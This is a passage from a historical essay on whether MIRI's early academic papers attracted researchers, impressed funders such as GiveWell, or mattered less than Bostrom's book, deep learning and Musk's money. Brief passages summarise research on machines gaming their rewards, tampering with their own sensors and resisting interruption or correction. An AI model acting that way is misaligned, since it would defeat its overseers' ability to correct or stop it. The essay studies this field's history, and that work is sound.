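2. Commenting once, in a reply, a review or a signature on a letter.
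3. Co-writing a paper with someone from the institute's circle.
4. Changing research, so that AI risk becomes a regular subject.
5. Recruiting others, for instance by editing books or founding a research centre.

Most of the academics in the table took an interest in AI risk before the institute's main papers came out in 2012 and 2013, so those papers can't have drawn them in.

| Academic | Field | First known interest | Furthest degree | Likeliest route |
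|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Chalmers | Philosophy | Early 1990s | Commenting, and getting others to comment | His own thinking, then the Singularity Summit |
| Stuart Russell | AI | By 1995 | Recruiting others | Progress in AI, arguments by Omohundro and Bostrom |
| Bill Hibbard | Computer science | By 2001 | Changing research | His own work, later papers from AGI-11 |
| Jason Matheny | Public health | By 2007 | Changing research | Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" |
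| Steve Omohundro | Computer science | By 2007 | Changing research | His own argument |
| Evan Williams | Philosophy | Before late 2011 | Citing | Yudkowsky's online book |
| Nick Beckstead | Philosophy | Before late 2011 | Changing research | "Astronomical Waste", then conversations |
| James Miller | Economics | Before late 2011 | Recruiting others | Yudkowsky's online writing |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer science | By 2011 | Recruiting others | A fellowship at the institute |
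| Huw Price | Philosophy | 2011 | Recruiting others | A conversation in a taxi |
| Murray Shanahan | AI | By 2012 | Changing research | Chalmers's article |
| Olle Häggström | Mathematics | Before 2013 | Changing research | Wide reading, including Yudkowsky |

### A critic's challenge

In November 2011, when LessWrong readers put questions to Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, one wrote that "essentially no academics" believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had recently said that building Friendly AI mostly required a rigorous understanding of AGI. The critic argued that, if so, AI researchers should have been able to recognise good work from the institute, but they hadn't. Most of the institute's listed publications, including the draft on timeless decision theory, were high-level arguments.

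James Miller, an economist at Smith College, disagreed. He was writing a book about the singularity, had read most of Yudkowsky's work and ended his game theory classes with some of it. He also praised two of Shulman's papers, one on evolution, written with Bostrom, and one on arms races. But he was already reading nearly everything the institute produced, so the papers probably hadn't drawn him in. Muehlhauser mentioned the overview chapter he had just written with Salamon, though only as a step towards making the institute's reasoning more transparent.

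Shulman replied that Chalmers and various other philosophers considered the decision theory a major advance, and that Chalmers, Omohundro, Miller and Bostrom had all said the institute's work helped them with their own. Evan Williams, by then a philosopher at Purdue University, had named three inspirations for his dissertation: John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which he discussed at greater length than the other two. Nick Beckstead, a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers, said he had gained a great deal from talking to the staff. Shulman admitted that these people were a minority and that the institute was not well integrated with universities.

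This answered the claim about academics in general, but not the one about AI researchers. Four of the six were philosophers, Miller was an economist, and Omohundro had left academic computer science years earlier. Most of what they valued also came from outside the journals: an unpublished theory, a document on a website and conversations.

Shulman added that Chalmers was frustrated because the institute had not done more to bring its decision theory to philosophers and decision theorists. This account is second-hand, but Shulman had little reason to invent a complaint about his own employer. It is some of the best evidence that neglecting papers hurt the institute, since a famous philosopher admired a result that his colleagues had no proper way to read or cite. Later events support Chalmers's complaint. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares put a full-length paper on functional decision theory online,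 which gave philosophers a definite version to argue with. Within two years the philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill, neither of whom accepted the theory, had each written a detailed criticism.

Someone else in the 2011 discussion observed that years of blogging had apparently not produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher for the institute. Shulman said growing numbers of talented mathematicians and computer scientists were interested, and some had started doctorates in AI. But the institute had no real research team for them to join, and better papers would not have solved that problem.

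### The people who came through papers

In June 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that several important people had come to the subject through papers by Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He named only Beckstead and Jason Matheny, a public health researcher, and credited Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" with drawing in both. That paper has little to do with AI. Bostrom argued that humanity could eventually support enormous numbers of people across the galaxy, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in reaching that future if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

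Muehlhauser's claim is probably true, but it is little evidence that the papers of 2010–2013 drew academics in, since "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and Yudkowsky's two chapters came out earlier. Matheny published his own article on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007. This shows that a good paper can draw people in, though it may take several years.

Beckstead's case also shows how hard it is to give a paper credit, because both a paper and conversations were said to have influenced him. Shulman said in 2011 that conversations with the institute's staff had helped Beckstead's academic work. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that "Astronomical Waste" had brought Beckstead to the subject. In the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that Beckstead's dissertation on the importance of the far future was partly due to conversations with FHI. The accounts are compatible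 if the paper caught his interest and the conversations kept it.

In that review, Muehlhauser also cited João Lourenço, who was writing a philosophy dissertation on moral enhancement, and Jeremy Miller, who was planning a thesis on universal measures of intelligence. He attributed both projects partly to conversations, not to papers. He wrote that experienced professors were "not yet knocking down our door", but that many graduate students were asking what they could work on. Some of the students' advisers had told him they would welcome ready-made project proposals, so MIRI planned to publish some.

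The outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* contains the closest thing to a survey of how people found MIRI. When someone first donated, did research or helped in some other way, Muehlhauser usually asked how they had become involved and traced the story back to their first contact. The most common answer was Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, followed by the Sequences. Papers were clearly not the usual first contact, though his sample mixed donors with researchers, and a paper might have persuaded someone who had first discovered MIRI through the fan fiction.

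According to the technical part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, by then it was also using workshops to identify promising mathematicians, and it published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all previous years combined.

### Academics who worked with the institute

Yampolskiy looks like the institute's greatest success. He took his doctorate in 2008 with work on recognising computer users by their behaviour. A few years later he was writing regularly about AI safety, and he went on to edit books on it with chapters by dozens of other people. The institute probably helped to draw him in, mainly through personal contact. He had been a visiting fellow there before he published with Fox and Sotala, so the joint papers came out of his involvement and can't have caused it.

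Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had been arguing with Yudkowsky for a decade. In 2001 he proposed building machines to love all human beings, and training them partly by having them recognise happy faces. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill space with tiny pictures of smiles, and repeated the objection in his AGI-11 paper.

One of the institute's papers seems to have changed what Hibbard worked on, though they can't have introduced him to the subject. At AGI-11, Daniel Dewey, then a research associate of the institute, presented "Learning What to Value". He argued that a machine built to maximise a reward might pursue it by means its designers never intended. At the same conference, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described a related problem, in which a machine might tamper with its own inputs so that everything seemed to be going well. Hibbard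 began his 2012 article "Model-based Utility Functions" with these problems. He proposed that a machine should first build a model of the world from its observations, then judge outcomes by that model rather than by the raw observations, so that it would gain nothing by fooling its own sensors.

Hibbard, an academic outside the institute's staff, took a problem from one of its few peer-reviewed papers and offered a solution within about a year, which is close to what Muehlhauser wanted from publishing. But Hibbard already had a connection to the institute, and he also became a research associate there.

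Orseau had reached the subject through his own theoretical work. MIRI interviewed him in 2013, and in 2016 he and Stuart Armstrong of FHI published a paper on machines that don't learn to resist interruption. Orseau might have written it without the interview. Muehlhauser thought interviews were the most efficient way to build relationships with experts. In the MIRI review he estimated that each took a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 hours for an in-depth blog post, and he had once allowed up to 800 hours for a review article.

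### After the book and the symposium

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, became more involved with AI risk than any other symposium author who had not already been close to the institute. His 2012 article was mostly about how strange a superintelligent mind might be. In 2015 he published a short book, *The Technological Singularity*, which also covered the dangers. Chalmers's article gave him an occasion to write on the subject, so any influence the institute had on him probably came through Chalmers.

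Chalmers continued to work mainly on consciousness and related questions. In 2023 he and Dennett signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dennett had shown little interest in that risk in 2012. But ChatGPT had been public for six months by then, and hundreds of academics with no connection to the symposium also signed the statement.

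Miller published his book in 2012 and later helped to edit the second Springer volume. Richard Loosemore, who had written a chapter of the first volume with Goertzel, attacked the institute's view in a 2014 paper. He argued that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not misread its instructions as absurdly as the institute's examples assumed. His engagement began before the institute's papers, however, as he had been arguing with Yudkowsky on mailing lists since about 2006.

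### Two mathematicians and one paper

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, offers the best evidence that a paper influenced someone with no position at the institute. In October 2013 another mathematician, David Sumpter, wrote a guest post on Häggström's blog that called talk of an intelligence explosion nonsense. Sumpter complained that scientists test models against data, and that nobody could do that for an intelligence explosion.

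In reply, Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, compared the subject to climate science. Nobody can yet test a forecast for 2100, but scientists can test the pieces they build it from, such as the greenhouse effect. He thought a theory of the intelligence explosion could also rest on testable pieces, though he admitted it was far less developed. He told Sumpter that anyone who wanted to estimate the probability of an explosion had to work on the substance of the question, and he pointed to "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which Yudkowsky had released about six months before. Häggström did not argue that an explosion was likely, but wrote that a key question was whether Yudkowsky's *k* was below 1 or far above it.

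Sumpter answered that he would love to take up the challenge but had nothing substantive to work on. He could build many plausible models, some predicting an explosion and others not, but he had no data to choose between them. He went back to his research on collective behaviour.

Häggström had already been thinking about the subject for a few years when Yudkowsky's report gave him a clear way to state the question. Sumpter, who had not shared that interest, saw the same question but did not pursue it. Häggström went on to write *Here Be Dragons* (2016), a book on dangerous technologies, and several academic articles on AI risk. He evidently didn't mind that the report had not been published in a journal.

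### What Stuart Russell says convinced him

The most important convert was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, which more than 1,300 universities use. Its first edition, from 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" In the late 1990s he ran a workshop on the long-term effects of AI and came away thinking most of his colleagues weren't interested.

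In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell wrote that by 2010 many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By 2013 he was convinced that the issue was possibly the most important facing humanity. That November he first tried out his ideas in public, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at a London art gallery.

Russell had a chance to know the institute's arguments before then. A commenter in a 2014 LessWrong discussion, *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, pointed out that the textbook's third edition, published at the end of 2009, explained the intelligence explosion and discussed Friendly AI. The edition also cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI. Someone in the discussion asked whether Russell had ever dealt with MIRI in person, and nobody knew. The passage may owe more to Norvig, who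 had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2007, than to Russell. If Russell was not convinced until about 2013, reading Yudkowsky's chapter can't have been enough.

Russell's own explanation was mostly about progress in AI, and GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), do not mention the institute. He said that the case for putting off the question had weakened over the previous five to ten years. Research had sped up, and companies could earn billions from small improvements. He added that some researchers still did not take the subject seriously because for years it had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. He recommended that GiveWell also talk to Bostrom, Shanahan, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell.

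Russell was more generous to particular arguments. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) summarised a debate on Edge.org in November 2014, in which he said that critics had refuted many weak arguments but had left the more substantial ones, from Omohundro, Bostrom and others, largely unchallenged. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell said that "the community" had gradually refined its arguments over the last few years. He thought the most convincing one was that a machine might be extremely good at pursuing a goal that wasn't quite right. Muehlhauser and Helm had made the same argument using a genie as their example, but Russell used Bostrom's example of a machine that covers the planet in paperclips.

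None of these accounts mentions a paper the institute wrote between 2010 and 2013. They may understate the institute's influence, because Russell wanted mainstream researchers to listen, and an Oxford professor was a much better authority to cite than a non-profit whose best-known writer had no degree. Still, his accounts from 2014 to 2019 are consistent, and they fit the dates.

One of Russell's collaborators did come from the institute. Dewey, who co-wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) with Russell and Tegmark, had written "Learning What to Value" as a research associate at the institute before moving to FHI.

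Russell then founded a centre for research on AI safety at Berkeley in 2016 and persuaded people of his own standing, neither of which the institute could do. Judea Pearl, who won computing's highest award for his work on reasoning under uncertainty, wrote in an endorsement printed in *Human Compatible* that the book had made him "a convert". He contrasted Russell, a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists". Publishers print endorsements to sell books, but this one shows that Pearl cared who was making the argument, and the institute's staff could not have matched Russell's career by publishing more papers.

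### From a taxi to Cambridge

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, took up the subject after sharing a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn said that in his more pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The next year they founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the astronomer Martin Rees. Tallinn, who also donated to the institute, had become concerned after reading Yudkowsky's essays online.

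The centre soon had well-known scientists as advisers. CSER's *Advisory Board additions* announced that Russell had joined the board, and he was a member by February 2014. That May the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) reported that three of the centre's advisers, Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Stephen Hawking, had joined the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on the risks of AI.

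So the institute's writing did help bring in some very prominent academics, through essays, a wealthy reader and a taxi ride. This would be hard to plan for, and citation counts would not include it.

### Citations and readers

Citation totals are a poor measure of whether the papers drew academics in. The literature on AI risk grew greatly after 2014, so a paper from 2012 could collect many citations without having recruited anyone. Individual early uses of the institute's work are more informative, because they show who was reading it and when.

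| Work from the institute | Who used it | Field | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Chalmers; Williams | Philosophy | 2010; before late 2011 |
| Yudkowsky's chapter on AI (2008) | Russell and Norvig; Chalmers | AI; philosophy | 2009; 2010 |
| "Learning What to Value" (2011) | Hibbard | Computer science | 2012 |
| "How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?" (2012) | Chalmers; Bostrom | Philosophy | 2012; 2014 |
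| The two chapters Muehlhauser co-wrote (2013) | Bostrom | Philosophy | 2014 |
| "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) | Häggström | Mathematics | 2013 |

The mainstream AI textbook used a chapter from before the academic push. The later papers reached mostly philosophers and people who already knew the institute. In January 2015, two years after the last of these papers, thousands of researchers began signing an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial. Muehlhauser (2015) reported in *February 2015 Newsletter* that the letter cited several MIRI papers. Many AI researchers saw the letter, though people who sign a letter seldom check its references.

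Page views are a rough measure of MIRI's wider readership. By February 2014, the page for "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" had about 3,500 views, compared with about 15,500 for Muehlhauser's blog post "When Will AI Be Created?" and about 13,500 for an interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. These figures exclude PDF downloads, which matter most for a paper. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI did not yet have a quantitative way to tell whether its research was achieving its aims, and suggested asking the people it hoped to influence.

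### Bostrom's book, deep learning and new money

Three other things happened around the time academics began to pay attention. From 2012, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, produced a run of impressive results. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million for the kind of research the open letter called for.

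Progress in deep learning best explains why academics became concerned when they did. Arguments about badly specified goals had been available since at least 2008, but the panel of AI researchers whose report appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses* saw little cause for alarm in 2009. By 2015 Russell could cite a program that had learned in a few hours to play Atari games better than people, using only the picture and the score. If a newborn baby did that, he told Quanta Magazine, "you would think it was possessed". Many who saw the program were simply delighted, however, so progress alone doesn't explain the concern. Researchers also needed an argument about what could go wrong, which Omohundro, Bostrom and the institute had supplied by then.

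Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought that argument to a much larger audience. MIRI noted in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) that the widely repeated warnings from Musk and Hawking seemed to draw heavily on the book. After his first year as a researcher at MIRI, Soares wrote that public discussion had advanced far faster than he had expected. He gave much of the credit to *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute, which distributed Musk's money. Since he worked at MIRI, he had every reason to credit its papers if he thought they deserved it. One person in a later discussion of academic publishing said they had dismissed Yudkowsky for years as glib and crankish because of his style, and took AI risk seriously only when Bostrom wrote about it.

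*Superintelligence* can't have convinced Russell, who gave his first public talk on AI risk eight months before it came out. The institute did contribute to the book, though. MIRI's staff spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts, and Bostrom cited both of the chapters Muehlhauser co-wrote. Bostrom also reused estimates he had made with Shulman of the computing needed to repeat evolution. Some readers therefore met the institute's work without knowing it. However, Bostrom had been publishing on superintelligence since the 1990s and would very probably have written a similar book without those papers.

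Musk's gift, 500 times the size of the institute's grant to Briggs, had the fastest visible effect. By the end of March 2015, about 300 research groups had applied for a share of it. Some applicants had probably cared about safety for years and lacked funds, while others may have given an existing project a new description. It is impossible to tell the two apart from an application alone. But a grant, unlike even a persuasive paper, lets a professor pay students to work on the problem.

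The signatures are also ambiguous evidence of whether academics were drawn in. The early signatories of CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* included Russell, Norvig, Shanahan, Orseau and the three founders of DeepMind, alongside Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Shane Legg, one of the DeepMind founders, was among the people Muehlhauser wanted to reach in 2012, but Legg had worried about superintelligence since before he helped found the company and had spoken at the institute's Summit in 2010.

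### Have journals become more open?

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, later found it very hard to publish on AI risk, which is evidence that the papers of 2010–2013 had not made it an ordinary academic subject. He and Klaus Prettner wrote a paper on what a small chance of human extinction from AI implies for economic policy, and concluded that in most circumstances even a very small probability justifies spending more to reduce the risk. Audiences at conferences and seminars liked the paper.

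Growiec (2025), in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, reported that seven journals had rejected a paper on the subject without sending it to referees. One was *Futures*, a journal about studying the future, which said that the topic was outside its scope. An eighth journal rejected the paper after review. One referee complained that the probabilities of doom were subjective and had no empirical support. Growiec answered that they had to be subjective, since nobody can collect data on past extinctions, and that the argument did not depend on any particular figure. The same referee found the definition of alignment too abstract to put into practice, and Growiec replied that nobody had yet solved alignment. Another objection was that the paper treated an AI takeover as irreversible.

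The referee also objected to the definition of "correctability". Growiec and Prettner had written "corrigibility", which means a machine's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and the referee apparently didn't recognise the term. MIRI researchers and Armstrong had introduced it to the field in a 2015 paper, and Growiec, an economist in Warsaw, was now using it as ordinary vocabulary.

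Growiec blamed economics journals' preference for studies based on data, because AI changes so fast that the data are out of date by the time anyone has analysed them. He also suspected that the idea of extinction frightens editors. The first explanation is more convincing, because it would apply to other speculative subjects too. In a separate comment, he wrote that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups, and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

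Eight rejections are less bad than they sound. By an informal count, the top five philosophy journals accepted 3% to 5% of submissions. If every journal accepted 5% of submissions at random, a paper would have a 66% chance of being rejected eight times in a row. If they accepted 20%, the chance would be 17%. A commenter on Growiec's post had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review, after many rejections, and had found it even harder to publish on surviving a nuclear winter.

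Growiec also had more success in publishing his work than the post suggests. His publication list shows that the paper came out in *Economic Modelling* in 2026, and that another journal had published his article on existential risk from AI in 2024. Philosophy seems to have opened up further to the subject. *Philosophical Studies*, which published Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis, has also published a special issue on AI safety. By contrast, the special issue that the institute's writers were counting on in 2011 fell through.

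Growiec is an academic who changed his research topic. In his seminar talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), he said that he used to study long-run growth ("the more, the better") and now studies the economics of transformative AI, including the risk of extinction. He says his work on growth theory led him there. He began writing popular articles on the subject in October 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT and ten years after that of *Singularity Hypotheses*.

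## Whether the papers made the institute more credible

Even if the papers attracted few academics, they could have made other people take the institute more seriously. Signs of this would be larger donations, recommendations from charity evaluators, endorsements from AI researchers and requests from journalists for the institute's views. GiveWell is the best test, because Karnofsky said publicly several times what would impress him.

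Karnofsky wrote in a blog post (GiveWell 2010) that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, though he was open to changing his mind. In the February 2011 interview, he accepted that a badly designed AI could threaten humanity's existence, but doubted that this team could do much about it, since the people best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. He wanted to see the institute do something that many had tried and few had managed, such as producing patents, publications or inventions that would sell. Its existing publications did not impress him because they were in philosophy, whose relevance he questioned.

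The staff answered that trying to publish in academic journals was one way of proving themselves. They were wary of patents and products, because knowledge that helped people build AGI could be dangerous. Karnofsky suggested harmless products, such as translation programs, but they disagreed. So they had little to offer him except papers and well-known supporters.

### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in a long post on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He had three main objections to its case:

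- Suppose the institute designed an AI that it believed to be Friendly, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
- The institute had neglected "tool" AI. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An *agent* would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that even a very intelligent program could work as a tool, which would be much safer and could help people solve the remaining problems.
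- AI might develop so differently from what the institute expected that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would not matter. He put the chance of this above 90% too.

Karnofsky wrote that the institute had published nothing that dealt clearly with these points. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, agreed that this was true of tool AI. In his chapters with Salamon and Helm, Muehlhauser had argued that it is hard to give a machine good goals, but Karnofsky was asking whether a machine needed goals of its own at all. So the papers had left out a question that mattered a great deal to a possible funder.

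Karnofsky also thought that if the institute had argued such important claims well, it should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had seen no public statement from either agreeing with the institute's specific views, and their talks suggested that they disagreed. The 2009 theft, equal to 22% of that year's budget, also bothered him. He thought the staff believed they were unusually rational but had achieved little to support that belief. He wrote that the institute's output of papers per person seemed low, and he gave "publish more papers" as an example of its "very vague goals".

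Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and added that endorsements or more impressive achievements, such as successful businesses, prestigious awards and clear innovations, might also change his mind. A few chapters in an edited volume were much less impressive than those. The standard was demanding, and a successful business would not have proved that anyone understood AI. But he later recalled feeling unqualified to judge the institute's ideas himself, and someone in that position has to look for signs of ability that an outsider can recognise.

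The endorsement closest to what he wanted came from Moshe Looks, who led work on AGI at Google. GiveWell (2011) posted an exchange in which Jaan Tallinn quoted Looks as telling AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. Looks said this at a conference in Oxford, before most of the papers came out.

### The institute's reply

Muehlhauser first responded by listing improvements since September 2011, starting with the large number of peer-reviewed papers due in 2012. He had a dozen more papers in development, and collaborators would do 80% to 95% of the work on them.

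This did not reassure everyone. In the discussion of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, one reader was suspicious of anyone who might do 5% of the work on a dozen papers, and of an organisation that paid $20,000 for a review of its own theory. Another comment cited the missing money and the publication record as reasons not to invest in the institute. Some people could evidently be put off by a thin record or by an obvious effort to improve it.

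A commenter on the critique itself, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made a better argument for publishing. He found the institute's papers "fluffy", partly because they argued for things he already thought obvious. But he still saw a strong case for paying for them, because people with publications are the ones who get calls from journalists and invitations to join panels.

Muehlhauser's full reply, in July, relied on a division of labour that he had first described before he ran the institute. FHI belonged to Oxford University, so it could supply academic credibility through peer-reviewed papers, books from Oxford University Press, conferences and media appearances. The institute was free to do research that academics would find weird and to find supporters in unusual ways, for which he cited the Sequences, the Harry Potter fan fiction and the Singularity Summit. He did not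 list the institute's own papers among its special strengths.

He admitted that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, to his knowledge, it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought the pages on Friendly AI in Russell and Norvig's textbook were more impressive than the three celebrity endorsements on the institute's donation page, but that edition of the textbook came out before the academic push began.

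In the reply, Muehlhauser argued that machines will eventually do most of the work, that they won't necessarily do what people like, that people can improve the odds, and that they should start now. He saved space by citing papers by the institute's writers for many of these steps. But one commenter compared the result unfavourably with Karnofsky's self-contained post, calling it a dry paper and complaining that it kept referring readers elsewhere for the real answer.

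Some of the answers were not in any paper. Muehlhauser wrote that AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. If the hardware for AI was ready long before the software, the first working program could run at once on billions of machines. The institute called this a *computing overhang* but had never described it in detail.

In a separate reply on tool AI, Yudkowsky argued that a tool can also go wrong in ways that people don't see, so somebody still needs to study what such programs would do. Muehlhauser added that people would have strong reasons to turn tools into agents, and that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might not. Companies have since turned language models that answered questions into agents that act for their users. Karnofsky was right that very useful tools could come first, but Muehlhauser was right that people would want to turn them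 into agents.

Muehlhauser had defended the institute partly by saying that its mission was broader than Karnofsky thought. Karnofsky argued in reply that an organisation with a broader mission has to be more impressive, because donors have less to check. He considered the Sequences, the fan fiction and the Summit to be the main evidence in the institute's favour, and had enjoyed all three, but did not find them sufficient. He also thought donors should compare the institute with every charity that wanted their money, not just those working on AI. Neither man, then, based his verdict on the papers. Karnofsky did not recommend the institute, but said he would keep watching for more impressive achievements.

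### What donors responded to

In its appeals to donors, the institute mentioned research alongside many other things. During Muehlhauser's first year as director, its list of plans for donors began with holding the Summit. By the spring of 2014, research came first. In its review of fundraising in 2013, MIRI asked for $1.7 million, citing among other reasons its three full-time researchers, who were publishing results and speaking at conferences.

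Donations were about 75% higher in the year from March 2013 than in the year before, but most of the increase came from one person. Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, gave $525,000 worth of its currency, XRP.

| Source, March 2013 to February 2014 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb | $525,000 |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 |
| Other individuals, with matching from employers | $690,000 |
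| Goods and services | $89,000 |
| Shopping and card schemes | $5,000 |
| Grants | $0 |

Without McCaleb's gift, the total would have grown by less than a fifth. Even that comparison is unreliable, because earlier supporters had sometimes bought Summit tickets instead of donating, and some had given mainly for rationality training, which a separate organisation had since taken over. The lack of grants is also significant, because foundations are the funders most likely to care about a publication record, but MIRI had only started applying to them in late 2013 and several applications were still pending.

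MIRI also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had found it and why they gave. Of the roughly 35 people who answered, 21 had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts and four through his fan fiction. Nearly all thought the mission was highly important, and about half mentioned the new technical research. The summary of their answers does not mention the review papers or the journal articles.

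A paper might reassure someone who had found the institute another way, so first contact isn't a full test of credibility. In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor had looked at the institute's blog and papers and done some fact-checking, but called this mostly "sanity-checking" after discussions on LessWrong had already convinced them. Without anything to check, the donor might have hesitated. Another donor, who commented on *MIRI’s Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013), had just posted a cheque for $10,000. This donor was happier with the institute than ever before, wanted more engagement with academics, and singled out a recent paper on logic, but already gave large sums.

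MIRI reported that it remained very hard to win donors who had not already spent time around effective altruism, rationality or AI risk, although the papers might have been expected to help most with such people. According to MIRI, its newsletter list grew by less than 10% in 2013, the year the Springer book came out. Most of the people at that year's two main events, a relaunch and a book launch, were close friends of the organisation.

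Better management probably did more than the papers to reassure donors. Shortly after the critique, a LessWrong reader described it to a friend studying accounting, who found that the institute had no external audit and said he would never donate to such an organisation. A commenter who was then helping the institute had already said, on *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, that charity evaluators would need to see a strategic plan, a whistleblower policy and a clearer case for the cause. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had begun making improvements before Muehlhauser arrived, and by May 2012 three or four people regularly checked the bank accounts. Muehlhauser introduced a donor database and monthly progress reports. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* notes that people later credited him with improving the institute's professionalism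 and its reputation with donors.

### The turn to mathematics

In its strategy for 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and mainly mathematical research. It had already sold the Summit. It doubted that more outreach would add much, and FHI and Cambridge's new centre, CSER, had a prestige it could not match. It cited the press coverage of CSER in November 2012 as an example. CSER had barely been founded and had no research of its own when journalists wrote about it, which suggests that the name of a university impressed them more than a list of papers would have.

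The institute gave its clearest judgement of its introductory papers in the same announcement. It called them highly useful because thousands of people read them on its website and staff sent them to dozens of personal contacts a month, not because many people found them in journals or academic books. A good working paper could have served both purposes. The institute thought the writing had been worthwhile, but attributed little of its benefit to the journals and publishers. With Bostrom's book and Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey on the way, it did not plan to pay for much more writing of this kind.

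The institute also thought academics were hard to persuade with research on how AI might develop, because such work crosses several fields, involves speculation and depends on assumptions they may reject. By contrast, a mathematician can get interested in a clear problem without first agreeing that machines might destroy the world.

Its first research workshop, held for four people in November 2012, had produced a problem and solution of this kind. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, someone could write "this sentence is false", which is true if it's false and false if it's true. The people at the workshop replaced truth with probability. Take the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 50%":

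- If a system gives the sentence 40%, it can tell that the sentence is true, so it should have given 100%.
- If it gives 60%, it can tell that the sentence is false, so it should have given 0%.
- It can only give exactly 50%. This would also make the sentence false, but the system can't tell. It knows its own probabilities to within any margin you like, but never exactly.

This matters for Friendly AI because a machine that rewrites itself has to reason about its own reasoning. In *MIRI’s April newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2013) reported that Tim Gowers commented on the draft within hours. Muehlhauser had once held up Gowers's Polymath Project as a model. No journal had accepted the draft yet. Further workshops would cost about $5,000 each, so the Briggs grant would have paid for four.

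Attention from Gowers gave MIRI a different kind of credibility than the earlier papers were meant to earn. He could find the proof interesting without thinking that AI was dangerous, which was why MIRI expected mathematics to be well received outside its own circle. The mathematics could show that the staff were capable, but it gave outsiders little reason to believe their warnings.

Academic attention was also only one reason for the change. In October 2013 Karnofsky and his two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, discussed strategy with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), shows that Muehlhauser valued the "traction" that technical work got with academics. But he also thought it attracted more brilliant people, and that some questions about strategy could be answered only by trying to build the systems.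 Yudkowsky cared less about influence. He wanted a community that would do the research rather than persuade others. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem.

After reviewing its papers, interviews and blog posts from 2013, MIRI concluded that writing up old ideas was usually a better use of time than developing new ones about strategy. It planned to ask intelligent critics for their objections, write answers, and then see whether the objections remained. Karnofsky's critique had shown why this might help. MIRI also mentioned in the review that GiveWell, when explaining its own research methods, had linked to one of the institute's blog posts, by Muehlhauser, about combining different models.

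By June 2014, MIRI was leaving most outreach to FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, according to its *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014).

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder that grew out of GiveWell. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) marked a large change from his organisation's position three years earlier, and now described the risks as plausible enough to justify preparation. It recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an online debate about the book as background, and also relied on Russell, the 2015 open letter and a conference that staff had attended. It did not recommend any of the institute's 2010–2013 papers as a starting point.

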